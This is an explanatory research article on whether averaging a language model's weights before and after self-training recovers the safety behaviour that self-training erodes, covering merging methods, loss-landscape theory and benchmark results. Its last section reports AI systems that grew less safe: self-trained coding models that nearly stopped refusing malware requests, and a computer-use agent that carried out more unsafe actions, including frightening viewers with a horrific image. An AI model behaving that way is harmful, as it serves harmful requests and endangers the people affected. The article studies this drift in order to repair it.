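# Weight interpolation and safety drift in self-improving language models

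## The proposal: average the new weights with the old

Weight interpolation combines two versions of a neural network by averaging their corresponding weights. Researchers first tried it on image classifiers, to preserve abilities that further training tends to erode. Some now use it on language models to protect safety behaviour. This protection could matter in self-training, in which a model trains on tasks or answers that it generated itself, because the model can get better at mathematics or programming but become less likely to refuse harmful requests. The proposal is to average the model's weights from before and after self-training. If it works, the resulting model keeps most of the new skill and recovers most of the original safety behaviour.

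### Weights, checkpoints and safety training

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting those numbers using examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a US government agency, lists pre-trained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints and weights of fine-tuned models as types of "model weights". Successive checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of weights in the same places, so anyone who has two of them can average them.

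Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text to produce what Bengio and colleagues call a base model, then refine it through post-training. Common post-training techniques include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The *aligned start* is the safety-trained checkpoint from which self-training begins.

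### One round of self-training

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, use a simple version of the loop. They take mathematics questions with known answers and have the model write several worked solutions to each, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. They discard every solution whose final answer is wrong, fine-tune the model on the rest, and use the new checkpoint to generate the next batch.

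Other versions don't use human questions. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model invents its own programming puzzles. It might propose a short program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the true output, which the model then tries to predict. A correct prediction earns a reward of 1. The reward for proposing the puzzle is one minus the model's average success rate on it, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the model solves a puzzle on two attempts out of eight, the proposal earns 0.75. The round ends with an update to the model based on both rewards.

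Both loops select mostly for correctness. Yuan and colleagues' filter and Zhao and colleagues' rewards contain no term for refusing a harmful request, so nothing in either loop corrects an update that happens to weaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues did notice that a Llama3.1-8b model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying chains of reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". This observation is anecdotal and doesn't establish a rate, and measured losses of safety need separate treatment.

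### Safety drift and attack success rate

Safety drift is the loss, during training, of safety behaviour the model had at the start. It can happen even when the training data is harmless. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe the typical case as a model that is fine-tuned on harmless medical, legal or coding text and then complies with requests it used to refuse. They measure drift as the drop in the model's refusal rate, averaged over seven benchmarks.

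The more common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. A lower ASR is safer. If a model complies with 3 of 200 such requests before training and 30 afterwards, its ASR has risen from 1.5% to 15%. Despite the word "attack", the requests often involve no trickery. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) put harmful instructions from two public collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, directly to the model and used an automatic classifier, WildGuard, to judge the replies.

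A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so Seth and colleagues also measure capability and report how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming. A merged model needs the same checks to show whether it keeps the skill as well as the safety.

### The formula, and a model with two weights

Write θ₀ for all the weights of the aligned start and θ₁ for all the weights of the self-trained checkpoint. The merged model is

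θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where the mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the share given to the newly trained model. At λ = 0 the formula returns the aligned start, and at λ = 1 it returns the self-trained checkpoint.

There is a second way to write this. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a *task vector* as the trained weights minus the starting weights, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and treat it as an object that one can scale, add to other models or subtract from them. Multiplying out the merging formula gives

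(1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) = θ₀ + λτ

so interpolating between the two models is the same operation as scaling the task vector by λ. Training moved the weights a certain distance in a certain direction. The merge keeps the direction and goes only part of the distance.

A toy model with two weights multiplies its input by the first weight and then multiplies the result by the second. Its weights are (1, 3) at the aligned start and (3, 1) at the trained checkpoint, so the task vector is (2, −2). The merged weights are (1.5, 2.5) a quarter of the way along, at λ = 0.25, and (2, 2) halfway.

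In this toy model, the aligned start and the trained checkpoint both multiply their input by 3, but the model halfway between them multiplies it by 4. Averaging the weights therefore need not average the behaviour, or even produce something in between. If each weight instead acted on its own input and the results were added, the merged model's output would be the exact average of the two original outputs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that this holds when fine-tuning changes only a network's final linear layer. They add that averaging all the layers of two networks typically fails, producing a network no more accurate than an untrained one. The exception is networks that share part of their training history, as an aligned start and its descendant do.

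### Two meanings of "base"

Self-training involves three checkpoints: the pretrained base, which has had no safety training; the aligned model, where self-training starts; and the self-trained model. Researchers use "base" for both of the first two. Farn and colleagues write θ_base for the aligned model. Seth and colleagues refer to an "aligned instruct base" in one place, but in another they subtract θ_base from θ_aligned, where θ_base must mean a model without the safety training. Yuan and colleagues call all their starting models base models, though two are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and the third is Llama2-7B, which they don't label as instruction-tuned.

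This distinction matters for safety. Merging a self-trained checkpoint with the aligned model it started from may restore some of the safety behaviour that model had, whereas the pretrained base never had any to restore. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged post-trained models with their pretrained bases to repair the overconfidence that post-training causes, and measured the effect on safety. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic output where higher scores are safer, the post-trained Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4. When the pretrained model made up one tenth of the mixture (λ = 0.9), the score was 58.2. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1.

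Hu and colleagues take some comfort from the claim that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained base, which anyone can already download. But in their own results, every Qwen merge scored slightly below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. These gaps are small, and toxicity is different from compliance with harmful requests. Still, the drop at λ = 0.9 is large enough that "merge with the base" is bad advice unless it specifies which base. And if self-training started from a pretrained base, merging back cannot restore safety training, because the model never had any.

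### Why the remedy appeals

Interpolation needs no safety data or further training, only the two checkpoints and a value for λ. The more obvious way to repair a model's safety is to train it on safety examples again, but Farn and colleagues object that the original alignment data are rarely available and that the usual substitute, examples written by other language models, is of doubtful quality.

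Seth and colleagues compare weight arithmetic with three other families of repair, and it compares well. Constrained fine-tuning requires the original training corpus and hours of computation. Unlearning requires an explicit set of harms to forget. Steering changes the model's internal activity each time it runs, so it doesn't produce a repaired checkpoint. Weight arithmetic produces a patched model in seconds, and Hu and colleagues note that it can run without the specialised processors that training requires. Some weight-arithmetic methods also require a pretrained checkpoint to isolate a "safety" direction, but plain interpolation requires only the new weights and the aligned starting checkpoint, which whoever runs a self-training loop will normally have kept.

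The claim that the method needs no safety data applies only to the repair. Someone still has to give the merged model harmful requests to find out whether the merge worked.

### From image classifiers to language models

Parameter averaging has been used in convex optimisation for decades. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces its use in neural networks to two results from 2018. The first was the discovery of low-error paths between separately trained networks. The second was a method that averaged checkpoints from a single training run to produce a model that generalised better.

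Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT in 2021 to address a problem similar to safety drift. The image model CLIP can recognise objects in photographs, sketches and sculptures without training for the task. In one comparison, fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered its average accuracy on five sets of less familiar images from 73.3% to 71.8%. Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on the unfamiliar images and also raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The recommended default was λ = 0.5. The proposal here uses the same method to preserve a language model's refusals, although nothing guarantees that refusing behaves like recognising objects.

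Interpolation is closely related to the *model soup*, which averages several models fine-tuned from the same starting point, rather than a model and its fine-tuned version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that a soup of all 72 of their fine-tuned CLIP models reached 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. A "greedy" soup, which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03%. Either soup takes no more compute to run than one model.

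Ilharco and colleagues used task vectors to change something like safety in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model, which is the merging formula with a negative λ. Toxic output fell from the original model's 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. A random vector of the same size had no effect, which is good evidence that the drop was due to the task vector's direction.

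*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) then interpolated between the weights of a language model before and after RLHF. The later weights were better aligned, while the earlier ones were better at skills that faded during RLHF (translation, reading comprehension), the reverse of the self-training case. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method compared, though it lowered the alignment reward somewhat. In Farn and colleagues' work, the aligned model was the earlier of the two, and the aim was to recover safety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied WiSE-FT to checkpoints from reasoning training, to combine the varied answers of early checkpoints with the first-try accuracy of late ones.

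The works do not agree on symbols, and in two of them the coefficient measures the share of the *earlier* weights.

| Work | Earlier weights | Later weights | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues, 2021 | CLIP before fine-tuning | CLIP after fine-tuning | λ = α |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | before RLHF | after RLHF | λ = α |
| Farn and colleagues | aligned start | fine-tuned on a task | λ as written |
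| Hu and colleagues | pretrained base | instruction-tuned | λ as written |
| *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* | earlier checkpoint | later checkpoint | λ = 1 − δ |
| Yuan and colleagues | original model | after a self-training round | λ = 1 − α |

### Three questions

Whether one merge helps is the easiest part of the proposal to test. Farn and colleagues tested it by measuring attack success rate (ASR) before and after merging. They trained their models on existing datasets, not on the models' own output, so the result applies to self-training only if self-generated data causes the same kind of drift.

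It is unclear whether merging still helps when it is repeated after every round of training. Small safety losses could add up over many rounds, and so could the skill lost in each merge. Yuan and colleagues merge with the original model after each of three self-training rounds, at λ = 0.5, and test the results on mathematics. One could instead merge each time with the weights from the start of that round, but this leaves the model freer to drift from its original, aligned state.

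It is still unclear how safety changes between the two sets of weights. If ASR climbs steadily with λ, a developer can trade skill against safety in small amounts, and a slightly wrong λ does little harm. If ASR stays flat and then jumps, a λ just below the jump keeps most of the skill with almost no loss of safety, but one just above it loses the safety that the merge was meant to preserve. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, toxicity scores fell steeply over the first tenth of the interpolation and, for Qwen, hardly changed after that. An abrupt change is therefore hard to rule out, at least when interpolating toward a pretrained base.

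## Theory: why averaging can work and why safety may change abruptly

Researchers can explain fairly well why averaging the weights of a model and its fine-tuned version usually works, though averaging fails for separately trained networks. This explanation covers loss and accuracy, but not how a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests changes along the path between the two sets of weights.

### Linear mode connectivity

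A network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Two trained networks with low loss are *linearly mode connected* if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, which researchers check by computing the loss at many points on the line. A rise in loss between the two networks is called a *barrier*.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of an image classifier, trained both on the same images in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. They defined barrier height as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and counted anything under 2% as no barrier. When they made the copies before any training, error in the middle of the line rose to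 the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small classifier, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Identical starting weights are therefore not enough, since the copies that separated before training had those too. The network must learn something before the copies separate. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, whether the task used photographs, quick drawings or chest X-rays. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. On photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned models was also much smaller, at 193, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch.

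A bound in Song and Zheng's survey shows why distance matters. If C is a cap on how sharply the loss can curve, then

loss at the midpoint − average loss of the two ends ≤ (C/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst case to a quarter. Song and Zheng also assume that training has brought both models to points where the loss is nearly level, but the inequality holds without that assumption. This is convenient here, because the aligned start has no reason to sit at a level point of the self-training loss. Nobody knows C for a large language model, so the bound explains why closeness helps without predicting how well any particular merge will do.

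Averaging independently trained networks has another problem besides distance. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. A layer of n units therefore has n! equivalent orderings, and two separate training runs will almost certainly arrive at different ones, so averaging their weights mixes units that do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuning keeps the pretrained model's ordering. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, showed this on one block of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The relevant weights of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. When Wang shuffled the hidden units of the pretrained block, its outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, but the similarity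 fell to 0.002.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear connectivity as common between models that share the early part of their training and between models whose units are matched afterwards. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses matching for independently trained vision and language models. A self-training loop can skip matching because the self-trained checkpoint descends from the aligned model it started from.

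A shared ancestor does not guarantee that interpolation will work, however. Wang measured loss on Wikipedia text while moving the blocks of several post-trained language models back towards their pretrained bases. For Qwen2.5 (two sizes), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B there was no barrier, and the loss fell smoothly by 0.04 to 0.09 nats. (An increase of one nat divides the probability that the model gives the correct next token by about 2.7, on average.) For Llama-3.2-1B the loss rose by 2.68 nats, which divides that probability by about 15. For the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. Those two also descend from the general Qwen base, but long further pre-training had moved them far from it. The specialised Qwen models had cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.75 with their bases, compared with more than 0.99 after ordinary post-training.

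The large rises are a little odd, since a pretrained base predicts ordinary text well. Wang interpolated the transformer blocks, and the embedding and output layers probably stayed at their later values and no longer matched them. If so, merging every weight would do less damage than these figures suggest. Either way, a short self-training run should resemble ordinary post-training more than a long second pre-training, so a barrier is unlikely. This inference is weaker for a very long self-training loop.

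### Why connectivity doesn't settle the safety question

Safety can change abruptly between two models even when no barrier separates them. Song and Zheng's definition requires only that the loss on the line between the models never exceed the loss at the worse end by more than a small tolerance. Suppose that the aligned start complies with 2% of harmful requests and the self-trained checkpoint with 30%. A merged model could comply with 2% up to λ = 0.1 and with 30% beyond that, and the two models would still count as connected if the compliance rate were used as the loss.

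Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger condition in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tuned copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and then interpolated between the copies. Their version of connectivity requires the merged model to score at least the weighted average of the copies' scores on every reward. This held in their experiments, which included summarisation and assistant tasks with the language model LLaMA-7B. If refusal rates obeyed the same rule, a half-and-half merge of models that refuse 98% and 70% of harmful requests would refuse at least 84%, and a sharp early drop in refusals would be impossible. But the rewards in these language tasks scored the quality of answers, and the mathematics of connectivity does not require refusal rates to obey the rule.

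### What the early merges achieved

The results that made merging popular were better than connectivity alone would predict. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of CLIP for WiSE-FT, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet but fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on less familiar images. The model halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either on both measures. All along the line between the two models, accuracy was at least the weighted average of theirs, which is an earlier form of Rame and colleagues' condition.

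In the same experiments, two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate ended within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but their accuracy on the unfamiliar images differed by as much as 8 points. Performance on the training task was a poor guide to what the model had lost elsewhere. Tracking only the mathematics score in a self-training loop can likewise miss drift in other areas.

In their work on model soups, Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error across a plane containing the original CLIP and two fine-tuned versions. The error formed a bowl with none of the three models at the bottom, which explains how an average can beat the models it combines. Averaging helped more when the angle between the two task vectors was larger. For a much larger image model, ViT-G, a greedy soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.78% for the best single model. Wortsman and colleagues also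 cautioned that a high learning rate can move a model out of the shared bowl. Merging may also give further training a better starting point. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, reinforcement learning from a merged checkpoint reached higher first-try accuracy, with less data, than the same training from an early or late checkpoint.

When Ilharco and colleagues used task arithmetic to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, subtracting a toxicity vector worked better than training the model directly against toxic text, which ruined its fluency. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the exercise on Llama-2-7B and found that plain subtraction could not remove toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The toxicity vector shared components with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning, for example on physics books and Roman novels,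 so subtracting it also removed useful capabilities. The paper therefore removed the shared components from the toxicity vector before subtracting it. Interpolation has a version of the same problem, because a self-training task vector contains both whatever improved the model's mathematics and whatever weakened its refusals, and λ scales the two together.

### SLERP, TIES and DARE

Many merging experiments use a variant of the basic formula. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves along an arc instead of a straight line:

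θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] θ₁

where Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes closer to the origin than either end does, and the arc avoids that shrinkage. For a model and its fine-tuned descendant the difference is negligible. With a cosine similarity of 0.99, at the loose end of what Wang measured after post-training, Ω is about 8 degrees and SLERP's halfway point weights each model by 0.501 instead of 0.5. Claims that SLERP preserves safety better than plain averaging therefore need some other explanation when the models are this close.

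TIES and DARE both edit task vectors before adding them to the starting weights, and Song and Zheng group them as sparsification methods. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES in 2023 to combine several fine-tuned models whose changes conflict. It sets all but the largest entries of each task vector to zero, then settles disagreements weight by weight. For weight j and K models,

sⱼ = sign(τ₁ⱼ + τ₂ⱼ + … + τ_Kⱼ)

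mⱼ = the average of the nonzero τₖⱼ whose sign is sⱼ

θ = θ₀ + λm

If three models change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the sum is positive, so TIES discards the −0.2 and averages the other two changes to get +0.4. A plain average of all three would give +0.2.

DARE, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024, drops changes at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

mⱼ = 0 with probability p, and τⱼ / (1 − p) otherwise

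θ = θ₀ + λm

At p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 0.02.

Neither TIES nor DARE adds much to plain interpolation when there is only one task vector. TIES has no conflicts to resolve, so it reduces to interpolation that ignores small changes. DARE gives the interpolated weights on average, but with added noise. It also moves the model further from the aligned start than plain interpolation at the same λ, by a factor of 1/√(1 − p), or about 3.2 when it resets nine tenths of the weights (p = 0.9).

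### A favourable case

A simple calculation shows why someone might expect a merge to keep most of the skill and little of the damage. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that capability along the line is a parabola that peaks at the self-trained checkpoint, and that safety loss is a parabola with its minimum at the aligned start. Write G for the total gain in capability from self-training and D for the total safety loss. Then

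capability gained at λ = G − G(1 − λ)² = G(2λ − λ²)

safety lost at λ = Dλ²

| λ | Share of the gain kept | Share of the safety loss incurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |

Averaging gives a good trade-off because a parabola is flat at its extreme point. Moving the weights slightly away from the aligned starting model barely reduces safety but improves skill quickly, while the last part of the move to the new model adds little skill and reduces safety a lot.

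Parabolas are a reasonable first guess because any smooth function looks like one close enough to its minimum or maximum. Rame and colleagues prove that their conditions approximately hold when the rewards are quadratic and curve along the same directions. They consider this simplification justified while the weights stay close together. Each assumption in the calculation can fail, though.

The aligned start may not be at a minimum of safety loss. Developers balance safety against helpfulness and train for a limited time, so moving the weights in some directions will reduce safety immediately. If the drop in safety is proportional to λ, a half merge causes 50% of the full drop instead of 25%. A little self-training could also make the model safer, if it moves the weights in a direction that lowers safety loss. If each merge in a repeated loop uses the weights from the start of that round,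 the assumption that they are at a minimum becomes doubtful from the second round on, because they have already moved away from the aligned start.

The self-trained checkpoint may not be at the peak of capability either. If training stopped while the model was still improving quickly, capability may rise more linearly with λ, and a halfway merge would keep only about half the gain. If training overshot, the peak is before λ = 1, and a merge can beat the new model. In WiSE-FT, for example, the parabola predicts 83.8% on ImageNet for the halfway model, which actually scored 86.8%.

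A long training run also takes the weights outside the region where the parabola is a good approximation. Beyond that region, the curve can have any shape, including one that rises into a barrier. Finally, the calculation treats safety loss as smooth, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) is based on pass-or-fail outcomes.

### How a smooth change can look abrupt

A model's tendency to refuse a request can decline steadily while its refusals vanish quite suddenly. Let the *margin* be positive when the model is more likely to refuse than comply, and negative when it is more likely to comply. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), converts the margin to a probability of refusal. If the margin falls linearly from 4 at the aligned start to −4 at the self-trained checkpoint, then margin = 4 − 8λ.

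| λ | Margin | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | −4 | 2% |

Moving λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the refusal rate by about 2 percentage points, while moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers it by 20. The weights change and the margin shrinks at constant rates throughout, but a given drop in the margin lowers a probability near 50% much more than one near 100%. This curve also violates Rame and colleagues' condition, because at λ = 0.75 the actual refusal rate is 12%, less than half the 26% weighted average of the two ends.

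The jump is sharper still if the model always picks its most probable reply, because it then switches from refusal to compliance on each request at a single value of λ. The shape of the overall ASR curve depends on how much the requests differ. If they all start with a margin near 4 and lose it at the same rate, the model switches on all of them near λ = 0.5 and the ASR rises abruptly. If the starting margins are instead spread evenly from 1 to 7, the switches are spread from λ = 0.125 to 0.875 and the ASR rises steadily. A benchmark of very similar requests can therefore show an abrupt jump that a more varied one would not.

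The sigmoid can also help preserve refusals. If the margin follows the favourable parabola, 4 − 8λ², the halfway model still refuses 88% of the time, and refusal doesn't fall to 50% until λ reaches about 0.71. A developer who sees 88% at the halfway point might conclude that half the safety margin is gone, or a quarter of it, depending on which curve they assume. Measuring the probability of refusal directly, as well as counting refusals, would show how much of the margin was left.

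Some evidence suggests that scoring contributes to abrupt changes in real models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that flat regions with steep edges, including *safety basins*, appear mainly when a benchmark marks generated answers as right or wrong. Results on likelihood-based benchmarks change smoothly. They argue that thresholds do not fully explain the basins, because a model inside a basin often rewords its answer and still gets it right. This argument seems inconclusive for safety, because even if thresholds were the full explanation, a model with a large margin in favour of refusing could reword its refusals freely.

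Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast safety can fall. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and average the benchmark score over that noise. The averaged score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most 1/(√(2π)σ) per unit of distance the weights move. This guarantees that the averaged score can't jump, but the bound is very weak. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003, which allows a perfect score to fall to zero within a distance of 0.0075. One training step that changes each of seven billion weights by 0.00001 covers a distance of about 0.8. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt loss of safety over the length of an ordinary task vector.

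### The Geometry of Alignment Collapse

The favourable case takes the trained checkpoint as given. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask how harmless training produces an unsafe checkpoint. This shouldn't happen by chance, because if safety depends on a few directions among billions, an update in a random direction will almost entirely miss them.

They measure safety loss as the KL divergence between the aligned model's answers and the trained model's answers on safety-relevant prompts. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. For a small change Δ in the weights,

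safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the answers respond to movement in each direction. The formula assumes that the aligned start is exactly optimal for safety, the same idealisation that the favourable parabola makes.

Their *alignment instability condition* has three parts. Safety must be concentrated in a few directions in which the curvature is at least κ. (Springer and colleagues write λ for this curvature, which has nothing to do with the mixing weight.) The training gradient g, whose opposite is the direction in which training first moves the weights, must be almost orthogonal to those sensitive directions, so that training at first looks safe. And the curvature of the training loss must bend the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ. Expanding the path for a short training time t gives

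θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first term points away from danger, or nearly so. The second need not, and it grows with t². Since safety loss goes with the square of movement in the sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least in proportion to κγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. On their account the sudden failures that people observe are really a smooth fourth-power curve. It also follows that a defence which checks only the initial direction of training will miss the danger.

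The mechanism is plausible, but the proof has a gap. The formula for safety loss omits an error of order t³, which the derivation of the final bound subtracts. The theorem covers only small t, where t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1). The lower bound can therefore be negative, which makes it uninformative because the quantity it bounds is never negative. The fourth power may still be right. If the initial movement left every safety-relevant probability exactly unchanged, those probabilities would change roughly with t² and the KL divergence with t⁴. But the condition requires only that the initial overlap be small, and the published argument doesn't account for the remainder.

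The experiments support other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe completions and found that a few directions dominated. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary mathematics problems, Qwen's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 and Llama's from 1.11 to 1.38. An overlap score, essentially τᵀFτ for the task vector τ, mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones.

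It didn't do so with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. LoRA training on the mathematics problems also left Llama's harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below where it began. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Springer and colleagues that degradation is "structurally inevitable" under their condition, unless the condition didn't hold in that case. No experiment tracked safety loss over training time to test whether it grows with the fourth power of time, and none measured γ, which Springer and colleagues think would take too much computation.

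### From the training path to the straight line

The fourth-power law describes the path that training takes, whereas a merge lies on the straight line between the path's ends. The two can differ a good deal. On the line, the change in the weights at λ is λτ, so the approximate formula for safety loss gives

½ (λτ)ᵀF(λτ) = λ² × ½ τᵀFτ

which is λ² times the loss at the trained checkpoint. However sharply the training path curved, the line between its ends has the parabola of the favourable case. The theory of alignment collapse is therefore no argument against merging. It even suggests a way to predict the result, since the overlap score is twice the coefficient of λ² in this formula.

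It does, however, suggest an alternative to merging, which is to use an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Take a model with two weights in which only the second affects safety, and let safety loss be the square of that weight. Suppose that training follows the curve (t, t²) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A half merge of the endpoints lands at (0.5, 0.5) and has 25% of the final safety loss. The checkpoint from halfway through training is at (0.5, 0.25) and has about 6%. The checkpoint is safer because training changes the second weight slowly at first, whereas merging moves both weights equally. In this example, a checkpoint has λ⁴ of the final safety loss, where λ is now the fraction of training completed.

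On this theory, stopping early may protect safety better than training to the end and merging back. The comparison isn't quite fair to merging, because changing the second weight reduced the training loss, so the merged model may have more skill. The theory also describes idealised training on one fixed loss, while a self-training loop changes its data. If the initial gradient already overlaps with the sensitive directions, the advantage of stopping early largely disappears, because safety loss then grows with the square of time on the training path too. Still, saving early checkpoints requires no extra training, so researchers should compare the merged model with an earlier checkpoint of equal skill from the same run before crediting merging with restoring safety.

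## What happens to safety when models train themselves

Merging can restore only the safety that self-training has removed, so it matters how much is lost. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured this loss in published models that other researchers had trained to improve skill. The training runs were not designed to damage safety.

### Scores before and after

Four of the models came from Absolute Zero, the loop in which a model invents programming puzzles and learns to solve them. These models started as general and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights. Shao and colleagues gave them the harmful requests in HarmBench (400), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). The safe rate is the share of replies that an automatic judge did not mark as harmful, or 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). For HEx-PHI, a reply counted as unsafe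 only if it got the worst of five scores. The researchers also gave the coding models the 160 requests for malicious software in RedCode-Gen.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe % | HEx-PHI, safe % | SALAD-Bench, safe % | RedCode-Gen, refused % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
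| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small. The 4.5-point drop on HarmBench is 18 requests out of 400, and a different set of 400 might have shown a smaller one. The 6.2-point drop on SALAD-Bench is about 1,300 requests, which is too many to attribute to the choice of requests. The coding models almost stopped refusing to write malware, perhaps because self-training had rewarded them for writing working code and never for refusing.

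Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 64.8% to 74.4% for the 7B general model and from 54.8% to 78.6% for the 14B coding model. A merge would have to keep most of these gains to be worthwhile.

Shao and colleagues also tested two agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on attempts at those tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's safe rate on the 2,000 test cases of Agent-SafetyBench fell after this training. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. On 140 cases from the RiOSWorld benchmark, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The share rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHA tests.

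SEAgent may have completed more unsafe tasks after self-training partly because it completed more tasks of every kind. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But the share of cases in which GPT-4o judged that the agent intended something unsafe also rose in most categories. For example, after self-training the agent inserted a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, which it had previously refused to do.

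### How much safety there was to lose

The Absolute Zero models gave harmful replies to between 30% and 36% of HarmBench requests before self-training started, because they were pretrained or coding models with little safety training. Merging them back towards their starting weights was therefore unlikely to bring harmful replies below those initial rates.

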